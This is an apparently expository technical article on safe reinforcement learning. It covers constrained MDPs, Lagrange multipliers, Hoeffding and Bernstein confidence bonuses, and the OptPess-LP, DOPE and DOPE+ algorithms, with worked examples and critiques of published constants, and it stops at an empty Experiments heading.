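# Pessimistic upper-confidence cost estimates in primal-dual constrained policy optimization

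## Cost budgets, Lagrange multipliers and confidence bounds

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. Each action receives a numerical reward, and the program looks for the decision rule, or policy, with the highest expected total reward. Many applications also have outcomes to limit. For example, a robot should finish its task without collisions, and a car should arrive soon without crossing the middle of the road. Safe reinforcement learning measures these unwanted outcomes with a second number, the cost, and sets a budget for it. The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

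The learner usually has to discover costs by trial, so it must keep within a limit on a quantity it can only estimate. One remedy is for the algorithm to be pessimistic. It adds an uncertainty bonus to each estimated cost, or tightens the budget by a margin, to err on the safe side while data are scarce. A Lagrange multiplier then weights cost against reward, which determines how much reward the algorithm gives up for safety.

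### The constrained problem

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, set the problem up in episodes of H steps. At each step the agent sees a state, picks an action, and receives a reward and a cost, each with a mean between 0 and 1. It then moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state, the action and the step. A policy π gives, for every state and step, a probability for each action. Write R(π) for the expected total reward over an episode and C(π) for the expected total cost. The task is to

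maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ τ,

where τ is the budget. The agent plays K episodes, and at the outset it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards nor the costs. It learns about a state and action only by visiting them.

Many papers state the same problem as a lower bound on utility instead of an upper bound on cost. For example, *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) requires the expected total utility to stay above a threshold b. If the utility of a step is 1 minus its cost, total utility is H minus total cost, so the constraint becomes a cost budget of H − b. The only difference is in the signs, so a cautious estimate is low for a utility but high for a cost.

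Example A has one state and one step (H = 1). A safe action has reward 0.2 and cost 0, a risky action has reward 1 and cost 0.5, and the budget is 0.25. A policy that takes the risky action with probability p has expected reward 0.2 + 0.8p and expected cost 0.5p, so the budget allows p up to 0.5. The best policy takes the risky action half the time and has expected reward 0.6.

The best policy under a constraint typically randomizes, as in example A, where the only definite choice within budget earns 0.2. A decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that picks one definite action in each situation, but Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that a constrained one may not. This breaks the standard planning method, backward induction, which works from the last step to the first and chooses the best action at each. An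 alternative is to plan over frequencies, meaning how often a policy visits each state and takes each action at each step. Reward and cost are both linear in these frequencies, so the constrained problem becomes a linear program. But the program has a variable for every combination of state, action and step, and Efroni and colleagues expect solving it to take a prohibitive amount of computation when the state space is large. Using the multiplier takes less computation.

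### A price per unit of cost

Pick a number λ ≥ 0 and charge the policy for every unit it spends over budget. The result is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − τ).

The multiplier λ sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. At λ = 2, one unit of cost cancels two units of reward, and each unit of unused budget adds two units to the objective. Fixing λ turns the problem into an ordinary unconstrained decision problem, where the reward at each step is the original reward minus λ times the cost, and backward induction solves it.

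Let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π, λ) over all policies. For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least R(π⋆), the reward of the best policy within budget, because the Lagrangian gives that policy no penalty and may give it a bonus. Each D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the reward achievable within budget, and the smallest is the tightest. If some policy's cost is strictly below the budget, the smallest bound equals R(π⋆), a property called strong duality. Ding and colleagues point out that this holds even though the Lagrangian is not concave in the policy, and without concavity strong duality is not generally guaranteed. The best multiplier, λ⋆, is the value that minimizes D.

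In example A, the safe action has a penalized reward of 0.2 for every λ, and the risky action has 1 − 0.5λ. These are equal at λ = 1.6. Adding the budget term 0.25λ gives D(1.6) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, which is the reward of the best feasible policy. D is higher at every other λ, so λ⋆ = 1.6.

A primal-dual algorithm searches for the policy and the price together by alternating two updates:

1. π_k = a policy that maximizes R(π) − λ_k C(π)
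2. λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + η (C(π_k) − τ))

The step size η sets how much one episode changes the multiplier. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when it stays under, and the floor at zero keeps the algorithm from rewarding cost. Because τ − C(π_k) is a slope of D at the current multiplier, the second line takes a step downhill on D. In example A, with η = 1 and a starting multiplier of zero, the algorithm takes the risky action in each of the first seven episodes, exceeding the budget by 0.25 and raising the multiplier by the same amount each time. In the eighth episode the multiplier is 1.75, the risky action is worth only 0.125, and the algorithm switches to the safe one.

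Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* that optimizing with λ fixed, even at λ⋆, is generally not equivalent to solving the constrained problem. In Example A, the best response is always the risky action when λ is just below 1.6 and always the safe action when it is just above. At exactly 1.6, every mixture of the two is equally good, including those that exceed the budget, so no fixed λ singles out the even split.

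Published algorithms vary the two lines of the recipe above. Efroni and colleagues analyze two multiplier methods. One solves for a new best policy in each episode. The other updates the current policy by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential factor that favors actions with a good value once the weighted cost is included. Liu and colleagues use a step size of 1 but divide the multiplier by a factor that grows like √k before using it to weight the cost, so the number their update tracks differs from the weight. None of these algorithms is given C(π_k), which the recipe requires, so each has to use an estimate.

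### Slack, and how high the price can go

A policy π̄ is strictly safe if C(π̄) < τ. The difference ξ = τ − C(π̄) is the slack, or Slater gap, and the assumption that some strictly safe policy exists goes by the name of Slater's condition. Slack limits the best multiplier, and the proof takes one line. By strong duality,

R(π⋆) = D(λ⋆) ≥ L(π̄, λ⋆) = R(π̄) + λ⋆ξ.

The inequality holds because D(λ⋆) is a maximum over all policies, π̄ among them. Rearranging, and using the fact that total reward lies between 0 and H, gives

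λ⋆ ≤ (R(π⋆) − R(π̄)) / ξ ≤ H / ξ.

The best multiplier can be read economically as the value of an extra unit of budget. If the best policy uses its whole budget, switching to π̄ frees ξ units of cost and loses R(π⋆) − R(π̄) of reward, so a unit of budget is worth at most (R(π⋆) − R(π̄))/ξ. If the best policy leaves some budget unused, extra budget is worth nothing and the best multiplier is zero. Ding and colleagues state the bound as this ratio, which is tighter than the H/ξ that Tran and colleagues use. When the total reward per episode is at most 1, the bound becomes 1/ξ, as in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A lemma in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) gives the same bound and extends it to the sum of the multipliers when there are several constraints.

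In example A the safe action has zero cost, so the slack is the whole budget, 0.25. The tighter bound gives (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.25 = 1.6, which equals the optimal multiplier. The looser bound, H/ξ, gives 4. Reducing the budget to 0.05 leaves the optimal multiplier at 1.6, since the two actions still trade reward for cost at the same rate, but raises H/ξ to 20. A designer who knows only the horizon and the slack must therefore allow for multipliers far above the optimal one, and the gap grows as the slack shrinks.

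Example B has three states, two actions, six steps and a budget of 3. One action always has zero cost, so a policy that only takes that action has a slack of 3, and the optimal multiplier is at most 6/3 = 2. A test problem in *DOPE* (2021), a paper on safe exploration, has the same number of states and actions and also has an action that never incurs a cost.

The bound matters in practice because many algorithms cap the multiplier. Ding and colleagues clip it at twice the horizon divided by the slack. Efroni and colleagues explain that without a cap, the multiplier-adjusted action values might grow without limit and the analysis would fail, while a cap that is too low would keep the multiplier from growing large enough to enforce the constraint. Setting the cap this way requires some knowledge of the slack, and algorithms differ in what they assume. Liu and colleagues treat two cases. In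 one, the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its cost in advance. In the other, it knows only the cost of such a policy, but not the policy itself.

### Confidence bounds

Suppose the agent has tried an action n times, and each try returned a cost between 0 and 1. The average ĉ is a natural estimate of the true mean cost c. How far off can it be? Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded observations, answers for any width w:

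P(|ĉ − c| ≥ w) ≤ 2 exp(−2nw²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for w gives a width of √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With δ = 0.05, the width is about 0.14 after 100 tries and about 0.07 after 400, so four times the data halves the width. Most of the square roots in this field come from this relationship. At this δ, an interval extending w on either side of the agent's average cost will contain the true cost at least 95 times in 100.

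A learning algorithm's proof requires such an interval to hold for every estimate, at every state, action and step, in all episodes at once. Liu and colleagues define a "good event" in which all these intervals hold and show that it occurs with probability at least 1 − δ. The failure probabilities of the separate intervals add up, so each must be small, but this only enlarges the logarithm in the interval widths. The phrase "with high probability" in the theorems refers to this event, and the theorems give no guarantee on the rare runs where it fails.

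An algorithm can plan with either end of the confidence interval. The lower end, estimate minus bonus, is the optimistic cost. Efroni and colleagues use it, with Hoeffding widths for the costs, because it keeps the true best policy within budget under the estimated costs in every episode, so the algorithm never rules that policy out. The upper end, estimate plus bonus, is the upper-confidence cost. If it is above the true cost everywhere, a policy that meets the budget under the upper-confidence costs also meets it under the true costs, provided the agent's transition probabilities are correct or the bonus also covers their error.

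If 100 tries of the risky action in example A give an average cost of exactly 0.5, the optimistic cost estimate is 0.36 and the upper-confidence estimate is 0.64. A planner using the optimistic estimate takes the risky action 69% of the time, for a true expected cost of 0.35, which exceeds the budget of 0.25 by two fifths. A planner using the upper-confidence estimate takes it 39% of the time, for a true expected cost of about 0.20 and a reward of 0.51, about a seventh less than the 0.6 available. Liu and colleagues combine pessimism about cost with optimism about reward, which draws the agent towards actions it has seldom tried.

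### Regret and the kinds of violation

Two questions then arise about any learning run: how much reward did it lose, and how badly did it break the budget? Regret answers the question about reward. It is the total shortfall against the best policy within budget,

Regret(K) = Σ_k [R(π⋆) − R(π_k)],

summed over the K episodes. For the budget there are several measures, and the choice among them decides what a guarantee is worth.

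- Cumulative violation is Σ_k [C(π_k) − τ]. Cautious episodes offset unsafe ones. Some authors call it soft violation, and many replace a negative total by zero.
- Hard violation is Σ_k max(0, C(π_k) − τ). Only the excesses count.
- Zero violation in every episode means that C(π_k) ≤ τ for all k, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Four ways of playing example A for 1,000 episodes show how far the measures come apart.

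| Behavior | Regret | Cumulative violation | Hard violation | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky action with probability ½ each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risky and safe action in turn | 0 | 0 | 125 | 500 |
| Always safe | 400 | −250 | 0 | 0 |
| Always risky | −400 | 250 | 250 | 1,000 |

An agent that alternates between the two actions has zero regret and zero cumulative violation, but it exceeds the budget every other episode. Zhou and colleagues show that hard violation, which sums only the excesses, can grow in proportion to the number of episodes even while soft violation, the signed sum, is zero. A bound on hard violation, however, also bounds soft violation. Efroni and colleagues call the offsetting "error cancellations". They bounded hard violation for their two algorithms that plan by linear programming, but only soft violation for their two multiplier algorithms,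 and they suspected that this difference was not just a limitation of their proof.

The last row also shows that regret can be negative, because an agent that exceeds the cost budget can earn more reward than any policy that stays within it. Low regret therefore means little unless we also consider the constraint violation.

Most theorems limit these sums of violation over K episodes to something that grows like √K. The average violation per episode then shrinks towards zero, but the total may keep growing throughout training. A stronger result, which Liu and colleagues call bounded violation, limits the total by an amount that does not depend on K. This still allows some unsafe episodes early on, unlike zero violation in every episode. The limit also depends on which policies the sum covers. Zhou and colleagues separate the policies their algorithm returns from the policies it executes,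 which include extra exploratory actions. The best limit on soft violation grows like √K for the returned policies, but faster, like K^(3/4), for the executed ones.

All of these measures, including zero violation, concern expected cost. The best policy in example A therefore never counts as violating the constraint, even though in half of all episodes it takes the risky action and incurs a cost of 0.5, twice the budget.

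## Building a cost estimate that errs on the high side

A cautious agent should overestimate rather than underestimate C(π), the expected cost of a policy, for every policy it might consider. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, it can do this by counting, averaging and adding two bonuses, one for noise in the observed costs and one for uncertainty about the transitions.

### Counts, averages and the noise bonus

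In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the agent counts how often it has taken action a in state s at step h in earlier episodes. Call this number n, with a separate n for every state, action and step. From those n visits the agent computes ĉ(s, a), the average cost it observed, and P̂(s′ | s, a), the fraction of visits after which it moved to state s′. The noise bonus is a Hoeffding width:

β = √(Z / n), with Z = ln(16 S² A H K / δ).

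Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and n is set to 1 for a state-action pair the agent has never tried. The product inside the logarithm is large because the bound has to cover a probability estimate for every combination of state, action, step, next state and possible value of n.

Example B has three states, two actions, six steps and a budget of 3. If the agent plays 200,000 episodes with δ = 0.01, Z is about 24.3. Covering a single estimate would need only ln(2/0.01), about 5.3, in place of Z, so covering all of the tens of millions of estimates makes the width only 2.1 times as large.

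On the good event, where all the intervals hold, ĉ + β lies above the true cost c at every state, action and step.

### Why the noise bonus is not enough

A policy's total cost depends on which states it reaches as well as on what each state costs. Suppose the agent already knows every cost exactly. Its first action leads with probability 0.62 to a state that costs 1 at each of the five remaining steps, and otherwise to a state that costs nothing. In 100 tries, the agent lands in the costly state 56 times, an ordinary sampling error. It estimates the expected cost as 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 and concludes that the action fits a budget of 3, although the true expected cost is 5 × 0.62 = 3.1.

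A bonus for cost noise would not help here, because the costs are noiseless. The error of 0.06 in a transition probability became an error of 0.3 in the total cost because five steps of cost depended on that transition. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism and Reward Optimism* that a policy can satisfy the constraint under inflated costs and an estimated transition model and still violate it under the true model. The remedy is to inflate the costs further, by enough to cover any underestimate that errors in the transition model might cause.

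### The value-difference lemma

How much is enough? The answer comes from an identity known as the value-difference lemma. Write C(π; g, Q) for the expected total cost of policy π when the cost function is g and the transition probabilities are Q, so that the true cost is C(π; c, P). Write V_{h+1}(s′) for the true expected cost that π still has ahead of it when it stands in s′ at step h+1. Then, for any π, g and Q,

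C(π; g, Q) − C(π; c, P) = E_Q [ Σ_h ( g − c + Σ_{s′} (Q − P)(s′) V_{h+1}(s′) ) ].

Inside the sum, g, c, Q and P are all evaluated at the state and action at step h. E_Q is the average over episodes in which π chooses the actions and Q determines the state transitions.

In the model with cost g and transitions Q, the expected remaining cost at step h is g plus the Q-average of the expected remaining cost at step h+1. In the true model, it is c plus the P-average of V_{h+1}. Subtracting the second from the first, then adding and subtracting the Q-average of V_{h+1}, shows that the gap at step h is g − c, plus (Q − P) applied to V_{h+1}, plus the Q-average of the gap at step h+1. Repeating this to the end of the episode, where the gap is zero, proves the identity.

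This version of the lemma suits a learning agent because the average is over the agent's own model, which it can simulate. The unknown V_{h+1} appears only inside the sum, where the bound 0 ≤ V_{h+1} ≤ H is enough.

### The proof that the estimate is an upper bound

Liu and colleagues define the upper-confidence cost as

c⁺ = ĉ + β + H S β,

where the last term is the transition bonus. On the good event the argument takes three steps.

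1. The average ĉ is at most β below c, so c⁺ − c is at least H S β.
2. Each of the S estimated probabilities is within β of the truth, and V_{h+1} is at most H. The transition term in the lemma, with Q = P̂, is therefore at least −H S β.
3. Put g = c⁺ and Q = P̂ into the lemma. Every term of the sum is at least H S β − H S β = 0, so C(π; c⁺, P̂) ≥ C(π; c, P).

None of these steps depends on how the agent chose π, so the bound holds for all policies at once. This matters because a planner searches for policies with low estimated cost, and so tends to select policies whose estimates are too low by chance. A confidence interval for one policy fixed in advance would not be valid for a policy selected this way.

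The upper-confidence cost can exceed 1, although no true cost does. Capping it at 1 would break the proof because the transition bonus at one step accounts for costs at later steps.

The proof also uses a larger transition bonus than it needs. At step h only H − h steps remain, so V_{h+1} is at most H − h, which is zero at the last step. Moreover, P̂ and P both sum to one, so subtracting a constant from V_{h+1} does not change (P̂ − P)V_{h+1}, and centering V_{h+1} halves the bound on its absolute value. The transition bonus at step h therefore shrinks from H S β to (H − h) S β / 2, and the three steps of the proof still hold. In example B, with equal counts everywhere, the bonuses over one episode then add up to 28.5β instead of 114β, a fourfold reduction that requires no new data or assumptions.

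### Bonuses that depend on the transition probabilities

The factor S comes from treating all next states alike. Yet a frequency near 0 or 1 is much more reliable than one near ½, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p). The empirical Bernstein inequality makes use of this. *DOPE* applies it to each next state, with p̂ = P̂(s′ | s, a) and L = ln(2SAHK/δ), and gets the radius

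r(s′) = √(4 p̂(1 − p̂) L / n) + 14L / (3n).

The transition bonus is then H times the sum of r(s′) over next states. Since the square roots of S probabilities add up to at most √S, the leading part of that sum is at most 2√(S L / n), which scales with √S rather than S.

The printed factor H should be 2H, however. The algorithm in *DOPE* plans with a transition model that it picks from the whole confidence set, rather than with P̂. The safety proof bounds the distance between this model and the true one by one radius, but each is only known to lie within one radius of P̂, so they can be two radii apart. Yu and colleagues also give 2H when they restate the bonus.

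With 2H in place, the worst-case leading term is 4H√S √(L/n), compared with H S √(Z/n) for Liu and colleagues. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the Bernstein form is guaranteed to be smaller only when there are more than 16 states. With 16 or fewer, it is smaller if the transitions are nearly deterministic but can otherwise be larger.

### A bonus that can rise with more data

Yu and colleagues found what they call a minor flaw in this construction. A bonus should shrink as data accumulate, but this one may not because it depends on p̂ as well as n.

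Example B shows how an extra observation can increase the bonus. Suppose that the first 10,000 visits to some state and action all led to the same next state. Every p̂ is then 0 or 1, so the square-root terms vanish and the transition bonus, including the factor 2H, is 0.354. If the next visit leads to a different state, two of the frequencies have a little variance, and the bonus rises to 0.376.

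The upper bound still holds if bonuses increase between episodes, because its proof treats each episode separately. But the argument that the algorithm can keep going fails, because it requires bonuses that never increase. *DOPE* argues that once a known safe policy fits the budget under the inflated costs, it will fit in every later episode.

The repair replaces the sum of radii by a quantity that depends only on the count. With ℓ = ln(HSAK/δ),

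ε = 2√(S ℓ / (n − 1)) + 14 S ℓ / (3(n − 1)),

where n − 1 counts as 1 if it is smaller. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ε is at least as large as the sum of radii, so 2Hε is still a valid transition bonus, and it can only fall as n grows. The repair has a price that Yu and colleagues do not dwell on. It gives up exactly the adaptivity that made the Bernstein form attractive. In the example above, the transition bonus after 10,000 visits goes from 0.354 to 2.22.

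### From the horizon to its square root

All the bonuses so far multiply the transition error by H, as if the whole episode's cost depended on each transition. Yu and colleagues instead use a bound on variance.

The derivation starts from the transition term of the lemma. Because the probabilities in both models sum to one, subtracting from V_{h+1} its mean over next states does not change the term. The error therefore depends on how much the future cost varies between the states the agent might reach next. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz again gives an error at step h of roughly √(S ℓ / n) times the standard deviation of V_{h+1} over next states.

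By the law of total variance, the expected one-step variances over an episode add up to no more than the variance of the episode's total cost. That variance is at most H², because the total lies between 0 and H. Yu and colleagues prove a lemma with a looser bound of 2H². Spread evenly over H steps, this is a standard deviation of about √(2H) per step. A crude bound puts the standard deviation at H for each step, which allows the variances to add up to H³.

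The resulting transition bonus is

8√H ε + 4S√(HA/K) + (2√(HK/A) ℓ + η) / (n − 1),

where η = (19HS + 2H^1.5 S + 10⁴ H² S²) ℓ².

In the leading term, 8√H replaces 2H, which lowers the regret bound by a factor of √H. The new coefficient is smaller only for episodes longer than 16 steps. For H = 30 it falls from 60 to about 44, but for the six steps of example B it rises from 12 to almost 20.

The other terms come from splitting products and bounding remainders. The term 4S√(HA/K) shrinks with the planned length of the run, not with visits. In example B it adds 0.09 to the cost of every step, or 0.56 over an episode. The term η contains the factor 10⁴ H² S², which theorists can ignore because it is divided by n rather than √n, but which anyone using the formula has to take into account.

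### Example B with the published constants

After 10,000 visits to a state and action at a given step, the formula of Liu and colleagues gives β = √(24.27 / 10,000) = 0.049. The total bonus is (1 + 6 × 3) × 0.049 = 0.94, for a cost that lies between 0 and 1. About 95% of the bonus accounts for uncertainty in the estimated transitions.

| Construction | Noise bonus | Transition bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
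| Liu and colleagues | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| *DOPE* with factor 2H, one next state seen | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| *DOPE* with factor 2H, three next states equally frequent | 0.07 | 1.91 | 1.98 |
| Repaired version of that bonus | 0.05 | 2.22 | 2.27 |
| Yu and colleagues, variance-based | 0.05 | about 135,000 | about 135,000 |

All rows use 10,000 visits, 200,000 episodes and δ = 0.01. The comparison slightly favors the later papers because their safety guarantees are weaker at the same δ. The guarantee can fail with probability up to δ (1%) for Liu and colleagues, 5δ (5%) for *DOPE* and 14δ (14%) for Yu and colleagues.

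With 10,000 visits everywhere, the bonus is 0.94, and the policy that always takes example B's free action has an upper-confidence cost of about 6 × 0.94 = 5.6. That is almost twice the budget, although the policy's true cost is zero. For this policy to pass, the bonus has to fall to 0.5, which takes about 35,000 visits to each state it reaches at each step. An agent that divides its 200,000 episodes evenly over the six state-action pairs has only about 33,000 visits to each at the end. The free-action policy then has an upper-confidence cost of 3.08, still over budget, and the agent finishes the run without any policy it can certify. Bringing the bonus down to 0.1 would take about a million visits to each pair at each step, or six million episodes. This is consistent with what *DOPE* reports from running the method of Liu and colleagues with its original confidence intervals: the agent kept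 to its baseline policy for very long stretches.

The variance-based formula, by contrast, could not be run as printed. Yu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a three-state problem with 30 steps, 200,000 episodes and a budget of 18. With the printed constants, the η term alone would leave a bonus of about 196,000 on a pair visited in every episode. No policy would ever have fit the budget, so their learning curves must come from a smaller bonus, although their description of the experiment mentions no rescaling. The absence of violations in that run is therefore evidence about a tuned bonus of unknown size, to which the theorem does not apply.

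I would not read this as carelessness peculiar to one paper.

Regret theorems leave out constants, so a proof can improve the dependence on H while making the bonus larger at every problem size anyone would simulate.

To tune the bonus, a designer keeps its 1/√n shape and shrinks the coefficient until the agent learns at a reasonable speed. In example B after 10,000 visits, any bonus between 0.05 and 0.94 still covers the noise in the costs, but the published proof no longer guarantees that it covers all the transition error. The tightened version of that proof gives this guarantee down to an average bonus of about 0.23 per step. Below that, the estimate may well stay above the true cost in practice, because the proof allows for every transition estimate being wrong by its full width, at every step, in the direction that makes the cost estimate too low. This depends on the problem, and a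 designer can check it only where the true cost of a policy is available, usually in a simulator.

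## Staying within budget in every episode

Only a short step separates a cautious cost estimate from a safe agent. If a policy π satisfies C(π; c⁺, P̂) ≤ τ, which we can call the cautious constraint, then

C(π; c, P) ≤ C(π; c⁺, P̂) ≤ τ.

The first inequality is the upper bound from the value-difference lemma, and the second is the cautious constraint itself. So on the good event, an agent that plays only policies satisfying this constraint stays within budget in every episode.

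Three algorithms work this way. Liu and colleagues proposed OptPess-LP, *DOPE* introduced the algorithm of that name, and Yu and colleagues refined it into DOPE+. All three start with a strictly safe baseline policy π̄, with slack ξ, that the agent knows in advance.

### One episode at a time

In each episode, OptPess-LP goes through four steps.

1. It computes ĉ, P̂ and the upper-confidence cost c⁺ from the data of all earlier episodes.
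2. It computes the upper-confidence cost of the baseline. If the result is τ − ξ/2 or more, it plays the baseline.
3. Otherwise it plays the policy with the highest predicted reward among all policies that satisfy the cautious constraint. A linear program over visit frequencies finds this policy.
4. It records what happened and updates the counts.

The test in step 2 stops at τ − ξ/2, which reserves half the slack so that the program can shift some probability towards more rewarding actions. Stopping at τ would be enough for safety, but a baseline that only just passed would leave no room for any other policy.

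DOPE replaces the test with a fixed opening phase. It plays the baseline for a preset number of episodes, K₀, and solves a program in every later episode. The program selects both a policy and the transition model in the confidence set that gives the most reward. Selecting the model this way requires the factor 2H in the transition bonus. It also makes the program larger, with a variable for every combination of state, action, next state and step. For a media-streaming test problem in *DOPE* with 21 states, two actions and ten steps, the program has 8,820 variables, compared with 420 for OptPess-LP.

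DOPE+ has the same structure as DOPE and differs in its variance-based bonus.

### Why the agent needs a baseline

The agent has no data before the first episode, so something else has to keep that episode within budget. For example, an episode might have a single step with two actions, one costing 0 and the other 1, and a budget of 0.25. The agent does not know which action is which. Any policy gives at least one action a probability of ½ or more, and if that action is the costly one, the expected cost is at least 0.5. No first policy is therefore safe in both possible cases.

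Sometimes the structure of the problem provides a safe baseline. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, study an agent that picks a drug dose for each patient, where a known response curve scales both benefit and toxicity. A dose of zero has no toxicity, so the agent needs no other baseline. Known limits on toxicity also let the agent certify a range of small doses as safe before the first patient arrives.

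The baseline must be strictly safe, meaning that its cost is below the budget. If its cost equaled the budget, any positive bonus would push its upper-confidence cost over the limit, and the agent would play the baseline forever. Liu and colleagues show that the agent doesn't need the baseline's exact cost, only an upper bound that is below the budget. They describe how to obtain this bound by playing the baseline repeatedly and averaging its total cost.

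The paper's confidence interval for this average is too narrow. Its width is √(ln(2K/δ) / (kH)) after k episodes, which would suit an average of kH separate costs between 0 and 1. But an episode's total cost can be as high as H, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a width of H√(ln(2K/δ) / (2k)), about ten times as wide for a six-step episode. With the wider interval, the estimate takes at most about 8H² ln(2K/δ) / ξ² episodes. That is of lower order than the opening phase that follows, so the paper's conclusion still holds.

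An agent without a baseline has to run some unsafe episodes to find one. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a method that first runs an estimation phase, in which any episode may break the constraint, and then plays only safe policies. Each unsafe episode adds at most a fixed amount to the violation, so the total does not depend on how long the agent runs. An agent with a poor baseline can look for a better one while keeping every episode within budget. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) bounds the regret of learning a baseline with more slack in this way. The search can help because the slack determines both the length of the opening phase and the regret after it.

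### How long the opening phase lasts

Whenever OptPess-LP plays the baseline, the baseline's upper-confidence cost exceeds its true cost by at least ξ/2, so over m such episodes the total excess is at least mξ/2. Each of these episodes also adds data in the states the baseline visits, which shrinks the bonuses there, so the total excess grows only like √m. Both bounds can hold only while m is below a constant divided by ξ². Halving a small slack ξ can therefore make the opening phase four times as long.

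The constants matter as much as the slack. In the version of example B that *DOPE* uses, the three states form a circle, the free action moves the agent one state along, and the costly action keeps it in place. If the baseline always takes the free action, every baseline episode follows the same six-step path, so the visit count at each step equals the number of past episodes. With a slack of 3, the baseline passes only once the bonus at each step falls below 0.25. For 200,000 planned episodes and δ = 0.01, OptPess-LP needs about 140,000 episodes to bring the bonus that low.

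The deterministic transitions favor DOPE's bonus. The same baseline satisfies its cautious constraint after about 4,400 episodes with the bonus as printed, or 8,300 with the corrected factor of 2H. It needs about 161,000 episodes with the repaired bonus of Yu and colleagues, which is longer than under OptPess-LP.

A better repair is for the agent to test the baseline in every episode, as OptPess-LP does, and play it whenever the test fails. DOPE needs a bonus that never rises only because its opening phase has a fixed end, after which the printed algorithm does not specify what to do when the program has no solution. With the repair, a temporary rise in the bonus would add a few baseline episodes without compromising safety. The counting argument above would still limit the number of baseline episodes, because it does not require bonuses to fall steadily.

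### What caution costs in reward

The best policy may violate the cautious constraint. In example A, suppose the agent knows that the safe action has zero cost and adds a bonus of 0.3 to its cost estimate for the risky action. The upper-confidence cost of the risky action is then 0.8, so the cautious constraint lets the agent take it with probability at most 0.25 / 0.8 = 0.3125, instead of 0.5. Expected reward falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and true expected cost is about 0.16, which leaves more than a third of the budget unused.

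This loss shrinks as the agent collects data on the risky action, but the greater danger is that the agent stops collecting that data. Suppose example A also has a third action, with reward 0.9 and cost 0.5, which the agent has already measured well. This action gains (0.9 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.4 units of reward per unit of budget. The risky action would gain 1.6, but suppose the agent has seldom tried it, so its cost has a bonus of 0.5. With an equal bonus on its reward, as in ordinary optimistic exploration, the risky action appears to gain only (0.8 + 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 1.3. The agent then uses its whole budget on the third action, never tries the risky one again, and loses 0.05 of reward in every later episode.

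The remedy is to inflate the reward of uncertain actions by more than their cost. How much more follows from a mixture of policies. Let B be the amount by which the upper-confidence cost of the best policy π⋆ exceeds the budget, and assume for simplicity that the agent knows the baseline's cost exactly. At the start of an episode, follow π⋆ with probability γ and the baseline otherwise. The upper-confidence cost of this mixture is

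γ(τ + B) + (1 − γ)(τ − ξ),

which is within budget as long as γ ≤ ξ / (ξ + B). Now add αB to the predicted reward of π⋆. With the largest allowed γ, the mixture's predicted reward is at least R(π⋆) exactly when

α ≥ (R(π⋆) − R(π̄)) / ξ.

Under the estimated transitions, some ordinary policy visits every state and action as often as this mixture does, so the linear program's search includes that policy. The policy the program selects therefore has a predicted reward of at least R(π⋆), even if π⋆ violates the cautious constraint.

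The ratio on the right is the bound on the best multiplier λ⋆ derived earlier. A cost bonus reduces the available budget, and the inflated reward bonus compensates for this at the highest rate at which a unit of budget could increase reward. In example A the ratio is 1.6, so a cost bonus of 0.3 requires a reward bonus of 0.48. The predicted reward is then 0.2 + 0.3125 × 1.28 = 0.6, which equals the best policy's reward.

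The agent does not know R(π⋆), so the algorithms use H in place of the reward difference, which gives a factor of H/ξ. Liu and colleagues use four times this factor. One doubling is needed because the opening test gives up half of the slack, and the other because the upper-confidence cost can exceed the true cost by twice the bonus. In example B their formula multiplies the width β by 171. After 10,000 visits the reward bonus is about 8.4 per step, although the reward cannot exceed 1, and the bonus falls below 1 only after about 710,000 visits. Until then the agent chooses among the permitted policies mostly by how uncertain they are. The inflated reward cannot make the agent unsafe, because it affects only the choice among policies that already satisfy the cautious constraint.

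*DOPE* inflates the reward by H/ξ times the transition bonus plus 3H/ξ times the noise bonus, as do Yu and colleagues. Yu and colleagues also cap the inflated reward, so they bound the shortfall in predicted reward instead of showing that there is none.

### The three regret bounds

The regret has two main sources. During the opening phase, each episode loses up to H. Afterwards, the regret comes from the gap between predicted and actual reward, which is largely the inflation. The agent keeps choosing policies with large reward bonuses and learns about the states and actions that have those bonuses, so the sum of the gaps grows like √K. The inflation's factor of H/ξ also appears in the regret.

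| Algorithm | Opening phase, in episodes | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H⁴S³A / min(ξ, ξ²) | (H³/ξ) √(S³AK) |
| DOPE | H⁴S²A / ξ² | (H³/ξ) √(S²AK) |
| DOPE+ | H³S²A / ξ² | (H^2.5/ξ) √(S²AK) |

The table leaves out constants, logarithms and regret terms that do not grow with K. Yu and colleagues compare their result with a worst-case lower bound of H^1.5 √(SAK). When the slack is a fixed fraction of H, the DOPE+ bound has the same dependence on H but is larger by a factor of √S. The lower bound comes from problems without constraints, so it does not show whether the factor H/ξ is unavoidable when the slack is small.

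One of the omitted terms in the *DOPE* proof is of size S⁴H⁹A / ξ², which is about 180 million in example B even without its constants and logarithms. The agent can collect at most 1.2 million in total reward over 200,000 six-step episodes, so the proof does not limit its regret at that length. The safety guarantee still holds from the first episode.

### Experiments

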